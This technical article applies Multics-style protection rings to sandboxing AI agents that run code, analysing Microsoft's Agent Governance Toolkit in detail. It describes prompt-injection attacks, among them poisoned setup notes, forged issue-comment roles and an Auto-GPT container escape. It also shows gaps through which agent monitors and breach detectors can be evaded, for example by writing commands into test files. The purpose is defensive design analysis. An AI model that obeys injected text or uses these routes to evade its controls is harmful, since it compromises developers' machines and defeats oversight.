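# Execution rings and privilege levels for sandboxing AI agent code

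## Protection rings and why agents that run code need them

Execution rings are ordered privilege levels for AI agents and the programs they run. Each ring is a set of permissions that includes those of every higher-numbered ring, so a lower number means more privilege. The aim is containment, which means that code in an outer, higher-numbered ring should be unable to tamper with more privileged code or to call it except through entry points built for that purpose. The idea comes from 1960s operating systems, especially Multics, a time-sharing system that MIT developed with Honeywell and, until 1969, Bell Telephone Laboratories. Several designs from 2026 apply it to AI agents, including the four rings of Microsoft's open-source Agent Governance Toolkit.

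### How an agent comes to run code

An agent is a language model that calls tools in a loop to reach a goal. The model only produces text. The ordinary software around it, called the harness, scans that text for tool calls, which are structured requests to take actions such as reading a file or running a shell command. The harness carries out each request and adds the result to the model's next input.

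Suppose a developer asks a coding agent to fix a broken build. The harness sends the model this request and a list of tools. The model responds with a tool call to run the build command. The harness runs the command, the build fails because a package is missing, and the harness returns the error text to the model. The model then requests the project's setup notes, followed by a shell command to install the package, which the harness also runs. A few turns later the build passes, and the loop ends when the model replies without a tool call.

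Now suppose a stranger has edited the setup notes to include an instruction to download a script and run it before building. The developer's request and the stranger's instruction both reach the model as text, and the model may follow either. Planting instructions in data the agent reads is called prompt injection. If it works, the harness runs the stranger's script like any other command, with all the permissions of the developer's account. The script can then copy login keys, alter other projects and open network connections.

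*Agent Data Injection Attacks are Realistic Threats to AI Agents* (2026) examined agents that generally will not run a command from an issue comment if an untrusted user wrote it. The paper's attack gets around this by corrupting the comment's author and role data, so that the command seems to come from a project maintainer. It worked against Anthropic's Claude Code, OpenAI's Codex and Google's Gemini CLI. The attacker needed only the ability to post comments to run commands on the developer's own machine.

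The model cannot supervise a script once it is running. *Towards Secure Agent Skills* (2026), an analysis of packages that bundle written instructions with scripts for an agent, notes that only a script's output returns to the model. The model therefore cannot distinguish a script that steals passwords and prints "setup complete" from one that did the setup and printed the same message. Reading the script beforehand offers only limited protection. The security company SafeDep demonstrated that a Python script can list the packages it needs without fixing their versions. The program that launches the script then installs whatever versions are current at that moment, which may include malicious code added after the review.

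### Unexpected code execution

OWASP, a non-profit that publishes widely used lists of software security risks, calls this kind of event Unexpected Code Execution. It is the fifth entry (ASI05) in the Top 10 for Agentic Applications, released in December 2025 (OWASP, 2025). *OWASP Top 10 for Agentic Applications* (Sotiropoulos, Katz and Del Rosario, 2025), the post that launched the list, ties the entry to "natural-language execution paths" that open new routes to remote code execution, in which an outsider runs code on someone else's machine. *Agentic Security* (Sotiropoulos, 2026), a talk by the list's co-lead, gives a working definition: agents generating or running unsafe code as part of a task. This covers shell commands, generated scripts and unsafe deserialization (turning stored data back into live program objects, which can trigger code).

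The talk's example is Auto-GPT, an early open-source agent. During a routine task, it opened an attacker-controlled web page, found instructions to download and run a script, and followed them. Auto-GPT was running inside a Docker container, a sandbox that isolates its processes from others but shares the host's kernel. The attacker's commands exploited mistakes in the container's configuration and escaped to the host.

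OWASP lists misuse of a permitted tool as a separate risk, ASI02. The tool works as designed, but the choice of target or the order of calls causes harm. Sotiropoulos describes a tool that accepts requests such as "clean old items". An attacker's input leads the agent to treat valid records as old, the tool deletes them, and the agent mails out a summary that includes the affected data. Every step stays within the agent's permissions. In the build example, deleting the failing tests with the ordinary file tool would be tool misuse, while running the stranger's script is unexpected code execution.

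The distinction is harder to draw when the permitted tool is a shell, since every command is then formally allowed. *The Agent Incident Registry* (2026), a catalogue of documented agent failures, offers a usable test by applying ASI05 when execution "reaches a path that should not have been executable". The registry allows several codes for one incident, which seems right to me for classification only if we keep the practical difference in view.

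The builder of a delete tool decides in advance what it can do, but a shell runs whatever command it is given, within the account's permissions. A list of allowed tools therefore does little against unexpected code execution, and the limits have to apply to the running code itself. *Distributing Security Controls Through Harness Engineering* (2026) reaches the same conclusion for coding agents, which commonly inherit the permissive credentials of the user who starts them. Its control for ASI05 is operating-system sandboxing, which it chooses on the assumption that the malicious text has already reached the model.

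### The ring model

Multics had a version of this problem because its users ran one another's programs. *A Hardware Architecture for Implementing Protection Rings* (Schroeder and Saltzer, 1972) gives the example of a user A who wants to let user B see a sensitive file, but only through a program of A's that records each access. B's process should be able to access the file while it runs A's program, but not while it runs B's own code. Permissions therefore have to change within a single process as execution passes from one program to another.

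Their solution gives each process a fixed number of rings, r in all, with the numbers 0 to r−1. Write P(k) for the set of permissions in ring k. The defining rule is

P(m) ⊆ P(n) whenever m > n.

The sets nest inside one another, with ring 0 the largest and ring r−1 the smallest. The Multics designers chose eight rings.

Memory in Multics consists of segments, separate blocks that hold either data or a program. Because of the nesting, if any ring may write to a segment, then every ring from 0 up to some highest number may write to it. One number is enough to record the permission, and the range it marks out is the write bracket. Each segment's descriptor, a short record that the processor consults on every access, holds three ring numbers with R1 ≤ R2 ≤ R3:

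- Rings 0 to R1 may write to the segment (the write bracket).
- Rings 0 to R2 may read it (the read bracket).
- Rings R1 to R2 may execute it (the execute bracket).
- Rings R2+1 to R3 may call it, but only at a gate (the gate extension).

Three on/off flags can also disable reading, writing or execution altogether. A gate is a fixed entry point through which less privileged code may call more privileged code.

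The execute bracket starts at R1 rather than 0 so that a privileged ring cannot run outer-ring code by accident. As a result, code that an outer ring can alter never runs with an inner ring's permissions. For example, if ring 4 can write to a segment, then R1 is at least 4, and no ring below 4 can execute that segment.

### A worked example with eight rings

For example, ordinary programs in ring 4 may read a spending ledger, but may change it only through a posting procedure that logs each entry. The ledger is a data segment with R1 = 3, R2 = 4 and R3 = 4, with reading and writing enabled and execution disabled. The posting procedure is a program segment with R1 = 3, R2 = 3 and R3 = 5, with reading and execution enabled and writing disabled. It has two gates, at locations 0 and 1.

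| Ring of the running code | Read the ledger | Write to the ledger | Call a gate of the posting procedure |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0–2 | Yes | Yes | The processor hands the call to the supervisor |
| 3 | Yes | Yes | Runs in ring 3 |
| 4 | Yes | No | Runs, after a switch to ring 3 |
| 5 | No | No | Runs, after a switch to ring 3 |
| 6–7 | No | No | No |

When a ring 4 program calls location 1, the processor finds that 4 lies in the gate extension and that location 1 is a gate. It switches the process to ring 3, the top of the execute bracket, so the posting procedure can write to the ledger. On return, the process goes back to ring 4. If the program instead calls location 40, just past the logging step, the processor blocks the transfer. Without gates, a caller could gain ring 3's permissions and skip the code meant to control their use.

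The caller might also try to turn the procedure against the ledger. Suppose the procedure writes a receipt to any address the caller supplies, and the caller supplies an address inside the ledger. The procedure is in ring 3 and may write there, so it would overwrite the accounts on the caller's behalf. Security engineers call a program in this position a confused deputy: it uses its own legitimate authority for someone else's purpose. The Multics hardware prevents this by checking each access against an effective ring, which is the largest of

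- the ring in which the process is running;
- the ring number stored with the pointer;
- the ring number in any stored address that the processor follows along the way;
- R1 of the segment that holds each such stored address, since R1 is the highest ring that could have altered it.

The pointer to the receipt came from ring 4, so the effective ring is 4. The ledger's write bracket ends at ring 3, so the processor blocks the write. In general, the check uses the permissions of the least privileged code that could have influenced the address.

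In this scheme, a ring protects code only from code in higher-numbered rings. Code in ring 3 is protected from code in ring 4 but not the reverse, and two programs in ring 4 of the same process have no protection from each other. A process can enter a lower-numbered ring only through a gate, but any procedure can move to a higher-numbered ring because doing so gives up permissions. Multics software also prevents a program in ring n from setting R1, R2 or R3 below n for any segment, so the program cannot create its own way into a lower-numbered ring.

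Schroeder and Saltzer describe how Multics used its eight rings. The core of the supervisor, which handled access control, input/output and the sharing of memory and processor, ran in ring 0, and the rest of the supervisor ran in ring 1. Rings 2 and 3 held protected subsystems that users built for one another, such as a proprietary compiler. Standard user programs ran in ring 4. Ring 5 was for programs still under test and untrusted programs borrowed from other users. Programs in rings 6 and 7 had no access to the supervisor's gates. A grading program in ring 4, for example, could run a student's work in ring 6. The stranger's script in the build example is a borrowed, untrusted program, so it would belong in ring 5.

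### Why a strict order, and why two levels remained

The strict ordering of rings limits the protection they can provide. In a fully general scheme, sets of permissions (called domains) could overlap in any way, and two programs could each be protected from the other. Schroeder and Saltzer concede that rings cannot provide this mutual protection for "mutually suspicious programs" in one process. They considered general domains a difficult research problem if the mechanism also had to be economical, simple, and usable without rewriting existing programs.

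Because the rings are ordered, the hardware can check a permission by comparing small integers. When a procedure in an outer ring calls one in an inner ring, the inner procedure automatically has access to any argument its caller could legitimately pass, and it needs no special gate to return. Calls from an inner ring to an outer one have neither advantage, and the hardware leaves them to supervisor software. Simplicity was also a security argument, because people will trust a mechanism only if they can understand all of it. The authors acknowledge that the theory came later. The designers first saw rings as a natural extension of the supervisor and user modes that many computers already had, and they chose the design partly because they were confident they could finish it.

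Robert Graham, Edward Glaser and Fernando Corbató suggested that extension. Graham's 1968 paper, *Protection in an Information Processing Utility*, proposed putting three ring numbers in each segment descriptor and a ring register in the processor, though software still had to handle every crossing. Multics first implemented rings in software on the Honeywell 645, which was built for two modes. The early system used only two supervisor rings and one user ring. The designers temporarily merged the two supervisor rings while they tuned the crossing code.

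Most systems since have stayed close to two levels. Today's common processors offer four rings. According to *The Computer System Trail* (2026), the kernel, the most privileged part of the operating system, usually runs in ring 0 and applications in ring 3, with device drivers nominally in between and ring 2 rarely used. Linux and Windows use only rings 0 and 3. The overhead of crossing between rings is probably part of the reason. Schroeder and Saltzer observed that when designers expect calls into the supervisor to have high overhead, they put whole packages inside it to avoid those calls. The Multics typewriter package needed protection for only two functions, copying data through shared buffers and starting the device, yet all of it ran in the lowest ring.

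When an agent runs a stranger's script, the script runs in user mode, as do the harness and the developer's editor and browser. The processor's rings keep all of them out of the kernel, but don't keep the script away from the developer's files or the harness. Something other than these rings has to provide the separation that Multics made between ring 4 and ring 5.

### Anderson's criteria

The mechanism that makes that distinction has to withstand code written to defeat it. In *Computer Security Technology Planning Study*, a report for the US Air Force, Anderson (1972) worked out what this requires. He considered a malicious user who has a legitimate account and can write and run programs, so a barrier around the whole system does not help. Injected code on a developer's machine is in much the same position.

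The report's answer is the reference monitor, which checks every reference that a program makes to data, devices or other programs against a list of what is authorized. Anderson sets three requirements for the mechanism that does the checking:

- It must be tamper-proof.
- It must always be invoked.
- It must be small enough for analysis and tests whose completeness can be assured.

The report then applies them to GCOS III, a Honeywell operating system of the time. The hardware confined each user's program to its own area of memory, but most of the operating system ran with that check suspended, even when acting for a user, so the check was not always invoked. The operating system and its supporting software contained 200,000 to 300,000 instructions, far too many to analyse completely. Several penetration exercises had already succeeded, which showed that the system was open to tampering.

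A language model's judgement fails the same criteria. Attackers can influence it through the text the model reads, as happened with the forged issue comments. The model doesn't check each file that a running script opens, and no one can test a large model completely. Training a model to refuse suspicious commands may well make attacks rarer, but a ring that depends on the model's judgement is not a reference monitor.

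### Rings in the processor, the operating system and the application

The word "ring" now refers to checks made in three different places. A processor enforces its rings on every instruction. If a program in ring 3 attempts a privileged instruction, the processor traps, meaning it stops the program and transfers control to the kernel. The program's author cannot avoid this by writing the code differently. But the processor works with instructions and memory, and has no representation of a project folder or an agent.

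An operating system enforces privilege levels when a program makes a system call, a request to the kernel to open a file, start a process or use the network. These checks can distinguish one account or folder from another, and they apply to a script just as they do to the harness that launched it. They depend in turn on the processor, which stops programs from rewriting the kernel. (Virtual machines use the processor to put a boundary around a whole operating system.)

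Application code can also define rings, and most recent designs for agents start with such rings. The harness, or a library inside it, compares an agent's ring with the ring a tool call requires, then runs or blocks the call. *From Attack Surface to Defense Architecture* (2026) proposes four rings for coding harnesses and specifies that they are not hardware rings. Its ring 0 is a reference monitor that checks every tool call before and after execution, and its ring 3 holds sandboxed workers that are offline by default and confined to specified workspace paths. Application-level rings can express rules that a kernel cannot, such as which agent may approve a release.

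Code can bypass rings in the harness. *AgentKernel* (2026) compares today's harnesses to libraries, which programs can use or not, whereas every program has to go through a kernel. An agent framework can therefore skip the guardrail or ignore the sandbox. The paper proposes a layer that controls the only interfaces through which agents reach models, tools and storage. This works only if there are no other interfaces, and a script with ordinary user permissions has others. When the agent asks to run the stranger's setup script, a ring in the harness applies only to the request to start it. The script then opens files through system calls, which go to the kernel without passing through the harness.

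## Matching agents and actions to rings

Choosing an agent's ring and the ring a tool call requires is difficult, though comparing the two is easy. Microsoft's Agent Governance Toolkit has the most complete published rules for choosing them.

Microsoft's Agent Governance Toolkit, released on 2 April 2026, is a set of libraries that attach to existing agent frameworks and intercept tool calls before they run. Microsoft's launch post, *Introducing the Agent Governance Toolkit*, compares agents to untrusted programs that share a machine, a problem that operating systems addressed with kernels, privilege rings and process isolation. The post also matches each of OWASP's ten risks to a part of the toolkit. For unintended code execution, that part is execution rings with resource limits.

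Imran Siddique, an engineering manager at Microsoft, created the toolkit. His earlier post, *Engineering the Agent Hypervisor*, modeled its rings on those of x86 processors and reserved Ring 0 for highly trusted agents that change access policies or run raw database commands. The current draft rules bar agents from Ring 0.

### Why rings instead of roles

Companies usually control permissions by assigning each person or program a role, such as analyst or release manager, with a fixed list of permissions. Microsoft's *ADR 0002* (2026), a design decision record, explains why the toolkit uses rings instead of roles while an agent is running. A role doesn't change with the agent's recent behavior or with whether its next action can be undone. The number of roles also grows, because different agents tend to need different ones. Four ordered rings give unknown agents a safe default and make refusals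 easier to explain.

A role system could also account for reversibility and recent behaviour by attaching conditions to each permission, so the main advantage of rings is their simplicity.

Microsoft acknowledges that rings are coarser than roles. If one agent should write to a reports folder and another to an invoice database, both need Ring 2 because both kinds of writing are reversible. Ring 2 alone would let either agent do the other's job. The toolkit therefore keeps roles for human administrators and adds narrower permissions on top of the rings. Microsoft's *AgentMesh Trust and Coordination* (2025) defines these as grants that name an action and a resource, along with lists of exceptions. The first agent might hold only a grant for `write:reports`.

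### Assigning a ring to an agent

Microsoft's *Agent Hypervisor Execution Control* (2026), a draft specification dated 17 May, requires exactly four rings. It assigns each agent to a ring based on its effective score, a trust score from 0 to 1.

| Ring | Name | Intended use | How an agent gets it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Root | Configuring the runtime and penalising agents | Never by score; a human engineer must approve Ring 0 operations separately |
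| 1 | Privileged | Irreversible actions | Score above 0.95, with consensus |
| 2 | Standard | Reversible actions | Score above 0.60 |
| 3 | Sandbox | Read-only actions and research | Any other score, or no score |

A score of exactly 0.95 gives Ring 2, and a score of exactly 0.60 gives Ring 3. An agent that scores 0.97 without consensus also gets Ring 2. The rule treats consensus as true or false, but the specification does not define who has to agree, so each organisation must decide that.

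By default, an agent also needs a score of at least 0.60 to join a session, the shared context in which agents work together. An agent at 0.40 cannot join, and an agent at 0.70 starts in Ring 2. With these two defaults, Ring 3 is almost empty at the start and later holds mainly agents whose scores fell after they joined. An operator who wants unproven agents to start in the Ring 3 sandbox has to lower the minimum score for joining.

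### Computing the trust score

The toolkit keeps trust scores in a registry. If an agent reports its own score to another agent, the toolkit treats that report as information only and uses the registry's score.

Microsoft's *AgentMesh Identity and Trust* (2026) specifies how the registry's figure changes. It is a whole number from 0 to 1,000, and new agents start at 500. Five dimensions of behaviour contribute to it:

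- policy compliance, with a weight of 0.25;
- security posture, such as the handling of credentials, with a weight of 0.25;
- output quality, with a weight of 0.20;
- resource efficiency, with a weight of 0.15;
- collaboration with other agents, with a weight of 0.15.

Each relevant event produces a signal v between 0 (bad) and 1 (good) for one dimension. The toolkit then updates that dimension's score s with an exponential moving average, which gives the newest signal a tenth of the weight:

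s(new) = 0.9 × s(old) + 0.1 × v

Trust also decays by 2 points for every hour without a positive signal, down to a floor of 100. A harmful event lowers the agent's trust by a further 100 points multiplied by the event's severity. Agents that have worked with that agent lose fewer points, and the loss spreads at most two steps through the network.

The ring rule needs a score from 0 to 1. Microsoft describes this score as reputation combined with "environmental factors" but gives no formula. The identity specification includes a separate score from 0 to 1 for plug-ins, but it forbids implementers from conflating the two. The calculations below divide the main score by 1,000, which is the natural guess. They also assume that an agent's five dimensions start with equal scores, and they leave out hourly decay and bonuses.

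On those assumptions, a new agent starts with a score of 0.50, in Ring 3. Three perfect signals in every dimension raise its score to about 0.64, which is enough for Ring 2. After 22 in every dimension, its score just passes 0.95. A busy agent might collect that many in an afternoon, and a malicious one could behave well for that long.

Microsoft's *Trust Score Calibration Guide* caps score gains at 50 points a day and requires seven days of observation before an agent moves up a trust tier, so going from 500 to above 950 takes at least ten days. The guide also computes the score differently, from compliance (35%), task success (25%), absence of anomalies (25%) and valid identity (15%), and starts a registered agent with a verified human sponsor at 600 instead of 500. An organisation that adopts the toolkit needs to check which formula its version uses.

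An agent can also enter a ring because another agent with a better reputation vouches for it. Microsoft's *Agent Hypervisor*, the documentation for the package that contains the rings, shows an agent with a score of 0.92 vouching for one with 0.45, which then gains Ring 2 access. If the second agent violates its stated intent, both lose trust.

### Assigning a ring to an action

The ring for an action comes from a descriptor, a short record about the tool that performs it. The descriptor names the function to call and, where one exists, a function to undo the action. It also declares whether the action is administrative, whether it only reads data, and whether it is fully, partly or not at all reversible. The required ring, meaning the least privileged ring from which the action is allowed, follows from the first rule that applies:

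1. An administrative action requires Ring 0.
2. An irreversible action that does more than read requires Ring 1.
3. A read-only action requires Ring 3.
4. Any other action requires Ring 2.

The check refuses every action that requires Ring 0, because agents cannot reach that ring through the standard interface. It allows an agent in ring a to take any other action if a ≤ q, where q is the ring the action requires. Permissions therefore nest as they did in Multics.

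The table below applies the check to three agents. In it, writing a file counts as reversible, and deployment, which puts a new version of a program into service, counts as irreversible.

| Agent | Read a file (Ring 3) | Write a file (Ring 2) | Deploy (Ring 1) | Change the runtime's settings (Ring 0) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Score 0.97 with consensus: Ring 1 | Allow | Allow | Allow | Deny |
| Score 0.80: Ring 2 | Allow | Allow | Deny | Deny |
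| Score 0.40: Ring 3 | Allow | Deny | Deny | Deny |

The table covers only the ring comparison. Separate resource limits can still block an action, and by default they give Ring 3 no file access. The specification lists a threshold of 0.70 for Ring 1 access, but no step of the access check uses it.

The ring a deployment requires depends on what its descriptor declares. Microsoft's *Tutorial 06 — Execution Sandboxing* classifies deployment to Kubernetes, a system that runs containers across many machines, as irreversible. A later example in the tutorial deploys to a staging server and includes a function that rolls the deployment back. If that deployment were declared reversible in its descriptor, it would need only Ring 2, and the agent at 0.80 could carry it out.

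That may be reasonable for a staging server, which exists for testing. But in production, a rollback restores the old program without recovering data the new version deleted or recalling emails it sent. The specification's validation rules check the format of names and addresses and the length of the undo period, but not whether the undo function works or whether a "read-only" action only reads.

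### The same numbers with different meanings

The thresholds differ between Microsoft's publications. *Agent Governance Toolkit* (mosiddi, 2026), posted on a Microsoft engineering blog a week after the launch, gives Ring 0 to agents that score at least 900 out of 1,000. Ring 1 starts at 700 and Ring 2 at 400. Under those thresholds, each agent in the table would move up one ring. The agent at 970 would reach Ring 0, where it could change policies, the agent at 800 Ring 1, and the agent at 400 Ring 2.

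A new agent with the default score of 500 would also qualify for Ring 2, although the post puts new agents in Ring 3. The post describes the thresholds and the number of rings as configurable. The May draft is safer on the most important point, because no score can give an agent access to Ring 0.

The toolkit's Rust package uses the same four ring numbers for different permissions. There, Ring 0 (Admin) has full tool access, Ring 1 (Standard) has a configurable set of tools, Ring 2 (Restricted) allows reading and approved writes, and Ring 3 (Sandboxed) allows no external access. The package puts ordinary agents in Ring 1, which the specification uses for irreversible actions. An operator who copied ring numbers from a Rust service to one that follows the specification would let ordinary agents make irreversible changes.

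### Where a "run this script" tool belongs

Descriptors work well for tools with one fixed effect, such as reading a file. The effect of a tool that runs scripts depends on the script, but the descriptor has no field for the script's contents. A script that lists a folder therefore needs the same ring as one that wipes a disk.

Inspecting each script before it runs cannot close this gap in general. Suppose a script performs a long calculation and deletes a folder if the calculation ever finishes. To predict the deletion, a checker must determine whether the calculation finishes. No program can do this for every calculation, a result that goes back to Alan Turing's work in 1936. Many real scripts are easier to judge, unless they download more code when they run, as in SafeDep's demonstration.

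None of the four rings is a comfortable place for the tool when scripts run directly on a developer's machine:

- Ring 3 requires a declaration that the tool only reads, which is false for most scripts.
- Ring 2 requires the effects to be reversible, and nobody can undo the sending of a login key to a stranger.
- Ring 1 follows from an honest descriptor, which would call the tool irreversible. The agent at 0.80 then cannot run a build, which gives its operator a reason to relax the declaration. The agent at 0.97 can still run anything, including a stranger's script.
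- Ring 0 fits if the script could alter the toolkit's own settings, as a script running under the same user account often can. In that case no agent can use the tool.

Ring 2 is defensible when something outside the script makes its effects reversible. For example, the harness could run the script in a disposable container that has a copy of the project but no login keys or network connection, and then delete the container. Running the same script directly on the machine would still need Ring 1 or Ring 0. It makes sense to offer the two ways of running it as separate tools with their own descriptors, since the difference in risk comes from where the script runs.

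Replacing the general tool ("run this script") with narrower commands ("run the tests") offers limited protection, because the tests are code in the project folder, where an agent in Ring 2 may be able to write. After a prompt injection, that agent could use the ordinary file tool to put an attacker's commands into a test file. A more privileged agent, or the developer, would then execute them on the next test run.

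The execute bracket in Multics blocked this route. The toolkit's rule for actions has no equivalent, because the descriptor does not record who can change the code a tool runs.

### Whether a good record predicts behaviour after prompt injection

The argument for trust scores is that an agent's permissions should change as the agent changes. Microsoft found that a score that decays over time was a much better fit than a fixed division between trusted and untrusted agents. A similar framework from AWS, Amazon's cloud business, assigns agents one of four levels of autonomy based on sustained scores on five dimensions.

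An agent's record helps predict ordinary failures. An agent that often exceeds its budget or misuses a tool this week will probably do so next week, and moving it to a less privileged ring limits the damage.

Prompt injection is different because an attacker chooses the text that the agent reads. A good record shows how the agent handled earlier pages and files, most of which were not written to mislead it. Two agents with the same model, instructions and tools should be about equally easy to mislead, even if one has behaved well for months and the other started today. The agent with the better record can do more harm because its higher score gives it more permissions.

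The score also reacts slowly. If an injection takes over an agent whose score is 0.80 and every later security signal is 0, the agent stays in Ring 2, because security has a quarter of the weight and the moving average brings the total toward 0.60 without reaching it. If the policy compliance signals are all 0 as well, the agent falls to Ring 3 after seven signals in each dimension. Direct penalties are faster, since two harmful events of severity 1 take the score from 800 to 600, but a stranger's script may need only one tool call to do its damage.

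The toolkit has another safeguard, which looks for sudden changes in behaviour. It compares the agent's actions over the last hour with a baseline from the last 30 days, using a measure called Kullback–Leibler divergence:

D = Σ p(x) × ln(p(x) / b(x))

Here p(x) is the share of recent actions of type x, and b(x) is the share in the baseline. The toolkit raises an alert when D exceeds 0.5. It needs at least ten actions, five recent and five from the baseline.

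This measure is sensitive to new types of action. If an agent takes 20 actions in an hour and one is of a type it has never used, D is about 0.95, because the toolkit gives the unseen type a baseline share of only about 10⁻¹⁰. But a coding agent runs shell commands all day, so if the toolkit records the stranger's script as another shell command, the mix of actions barely changes. Even when the measure does trigger an alert, the action has already happened.

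Multics handled untrusted influence differently, using the effective ring to reduce permissions at the moment of access. An agent system could apply the same idea by treating a tool call as a Ring 3 request whenever the model has outside text in its input. The toolkit's access check has no such step, so an agent in Ring 2 keeps its Ring 2 permissions after reading a page that contains a prompt injection. Microsoft's *Known Limitations & Design Boundaries* acknowledges that the toolkit does not detect prompt injection that arrives through data. Under the Multics approach, however, coding agents would be unable to write files much of the time, because they read outside text in many tasks.

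### Defaults, demotion and tool allowlists

An operator who does not want to rely on an agent's record can keep the agent in Ring 3. The toolkit already puts agents without a computed ring there. For other agents, the operator can set a trust ceiling, which caps the score every time it changes. If the effective score is the main score divided by 1,000, a ceiling of 600 keeps an agent in Ring 3 however well it behaves. This could suit an agent that reads web pages and reports on them, but it would not suit one that must write files to repair a build.

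Demotion moves an agent that starts well and then misbehaves to a less privileged ring. Microsoft specifies a check that compares an agent's current ring with the ring its latest score would give. The specification recommends demotion when the score falls too low, but allows exceptions. Elevation, a temporary move to a more privileged ring, follows separate rules.

A ring breach can trigger demotion sooner. The toolkit's breach detector looks for attempts at actions above the agent's ring. Microsoft classes an attempt one ring above as a warning, two rings above as high severity and three as critical, and lists immediate demotion among the responses. This could stop an injected agent after its first attempt to deploy something without permission. It does not help if the agent runs the stranger's script with a tool that its ring allows, because that isn't a breach.

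For unexpected code execution, the most direct of these controls is an allowlist of the tools an agent may call. In the tutorial's example lists for each ring, Ring 3 agents may search the web and read files. Ring 2 agents may also write files and call outside services, but are explicitly forbidden to delete files or execute code. Under the Ring 2 list, even if an injection completely controls the agent at 0.80, the agent cannot call the code-execution tool. It could still write code to a file that something else runs, as in the test example, so some risk remains.

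The tutorial's rule for Ring 1 is much weaker because it allows every tool except one that drops a database. An agent in Ring 1 can therefore execute code, and that code could drop the database if it has access to the necessary credentials.

Operators also have to check that their rules are active. Microsoft warns that the toolkit's policy engine allows every action if no policies are loaded. For production, it recommends a strict mode that denies any action without an explicit rule. Strict mode works well for an agent with a short list of narrow tools, but less well for a coding agent, which usually needs a shell.

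## What each ring may touch

An agent that passes the ring comparison may still lack access to the resources its tool call needs. The toolkit checks separately for network access, files and new processes, and it limits how many tools an agent may run at once. Microsoft specifies these defaults:

| Ring | Network | File scope | May start processes | Tools at once |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Yes | Full | Yes | 32 |
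| 1 | Yes | Full | Yes | 16 |
| 2 | Listed destinations | Scoped | Yes | 8 |
| 3 | No | None | No | 2 |

There are four possible file scopes:

- None: no file access.
- Session: only the agent's own session directory.
- Scoped: the agent's own directories, plus any paths that it has an explicit grant to use.
- Full: the whole file system.

No ring has the session scope by default. A separate setting turns writing on or off, so an operator can make any scope read-only.

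Ring 1 has the same access as Ring 0 apart from the number of tools, which weakens the rule that keeps agents out of Ring 0. A Ring 1 agent is not allowed to call a tool that changes the runtime's settings. But with full file scope, it could edit the settings file using an ordinary file tool if the account running that tool can write there. An operator can prevent this by keeping the settings under a different account.

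An empty list of network destinations for Ring 2 permits every destination. To block them all, an operator has to turn network access off rather than leave the list empty.

In the build example, a list that allows only the official package registry would stop the agent's own download tool from fetching the stranger's script. But Ring 2 agents may also start a shell, and whether the list restricts programs in that shell depends on where the check runs. A separate package, Microsoft's *agt-sandbox*, can run such programs in containers or small virtual machines.

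### What an agent in Ring 3 can do

A Ring 3 agent's request to read a file passes the ring comparison but fails the resource check, because the file scope is "none". Web research fails too, because the ring has no network access.

Ring 3 agents can still call tools, up to two at a time, as long as the tools need no files, network or new processes. Examples include a calculator and a date format checker. The agents can also analyse any text that the harness puts in their input. For example, the harness could open a supplier's contract and ask a Ring 3 agent to summarise it. If the contract contains a prompt injection, the agent can do little beyond returning a misleading summary, though this could still deceive a more privileged agent that reads it later.

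Microsoft's *Execution Sandboxing*, the tutorial with the example tool lists, describes Ring 3 as having no network access and no writes, but doesn't rule out reads. The tutorial's Ring 3 list includes file reading and web search tools. Under the specification's defaults, these would pass the allowlist and then fail the resource check.

An operator could loosen the defaults to make both tools work, but the combination is risky. A search query is an outgoing message, so an agent under an attacker's control could read a login key from a file and send it out in a query.

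The documentation for fuseraft-cli, a command-line tool built on the toolkit, describes a more practical version of Ring 3, in which agents may read and list files but may not write or delete them, run shell commands or make web requests. A file sandbox determines which paths an agent may use, the ring determines what it may do there, and a tool call must pass both checks. An operator can make a reviewing agent read-only by setting its trust score below 0.60.

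With Microsoft's settings, an operator could get much the same result by giving Ring 3 the session scope, turning writing off, and leaving the network off. The agent could then read the files it needs for its task but would have no direct way to send them anywhere.

### How the rate limits work

Each agent also has a limit on how quickly it can make requests. The toolkit enforces it with a token bucket, a counter that refills at a steady rate up to a maximum:

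tokens = min(capacity, tokens + rate × elapsed time)

The bucket starts full, and each request normally uses one token. If less than one token remains, the toolkit rejects the request. The capacity therefore sets the largest burst, and the rate sets the long-run speed.

In Ring 3, the rate is 5 tokens a second and the capacity is 10. If an agent makes 11 requests almost at once, the first 10 succeed and the eleventh fails. The agent can make another request after 0.2 seconds, and the bucket is full again after two seconds without requests. An agent that uses every token as it arrives can make 10 + 5 × 3,600 = 18,010 requests in its first hour.

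*Execution Sandboxing* gives a much lower limit of 10 calls a minute for Ring 3, or 600 an hour. The figures differ for the other rings too:

| Ring | Specification: rate per second, burst | Most requests in the first hour | Tutorial: calls per minute | Calls per hour |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100, 200 | 360,200 | Unlimited | Unlimited |
| 1 | 50, 100 | 180,100 | 1,000 | 60,000 |
| 2 | 20, 40 | 72,040 | 100 | 6,000 |
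| 3 | 5, 10 | 18,010 | 10 | 600 |

A later tutorial, Microsoft's *Kill Switch & Rate Limiting*, uses the specification's figures. According to Microsoft's *Agent Runtime*, the package in the earlier tutorial is a thin wrapper around the hypervisor package in the later one, so both tutorials describe the same underlying product. An operator should therefore set the limits explicitly.

The gap between 600 and 18,010 matters. Suppose an agent takes three seconds per turn and makes one tool call each turn, or 20 calls a minute. The tutorial's limit would reject about half of them. The specification's limit of 5 requests a second would never affect this agent. It mainly restricts software in a tight loop or an agent that makes many calls in parallel.

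An operator who wants roughly the tutorial's limit can set the rate to one token every six seconds and keep the burst of 10, which allows 610 requests in the first hour. The toolkit also lets a request use more than one token, which suits resource-intensive tools. Neither setting limits the total over a long task, so Microsoft also offers a fixed cap on tool calls.

Rate limits do little against the stranger's script, since starting it normally uses only one token. Microsoft's *Agent Governance Toolkit Threat Model* lists rate controls as a defence against denial of service, in which runaway agents or resource-intensive loops overload a system.

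Because each agent has its own bucket, an attacker who could start 100 agents in Ring 3 would get 500 requests a second. The toolkit has a second limiter for services that many agents share, with a default of 10 requests a second per agent and 100 for all agents together. Each request needs a token from both the agent's bucket and the shared one. This protects the service, but ten agents running at their full rate can use up the shared allowance and block the other agents.

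The default rate limit in Ring 3 can also keep an agent's breach score below the alert threshold. In the later tutorial, Microsoft calculates this score by dividing the agent's calls per second over the last minute by an expected rate, 10 in the example, and multiplying by the number of rings between the agent and the action. A Ring 3 agent can make at most 310 calls in a minute, or about 5.2 a second. If every call attempts a Ring 0 action, the ring check still denies them all, but the score is only about 0.52 × 3 = 1.55, and the detector raises no alert below 2.

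### When a ring is missing from the settings

The toolkit applies Ring 3's limits when an agent's ring is missing from the table of resource limits, but Ring 2's rate when the ring is missing from the table of rate limits. An agent whose ring is missing from both tables would have no access to files or the network and could not start new processes, but it could make requests four times as fast as a Ring 3 agent.

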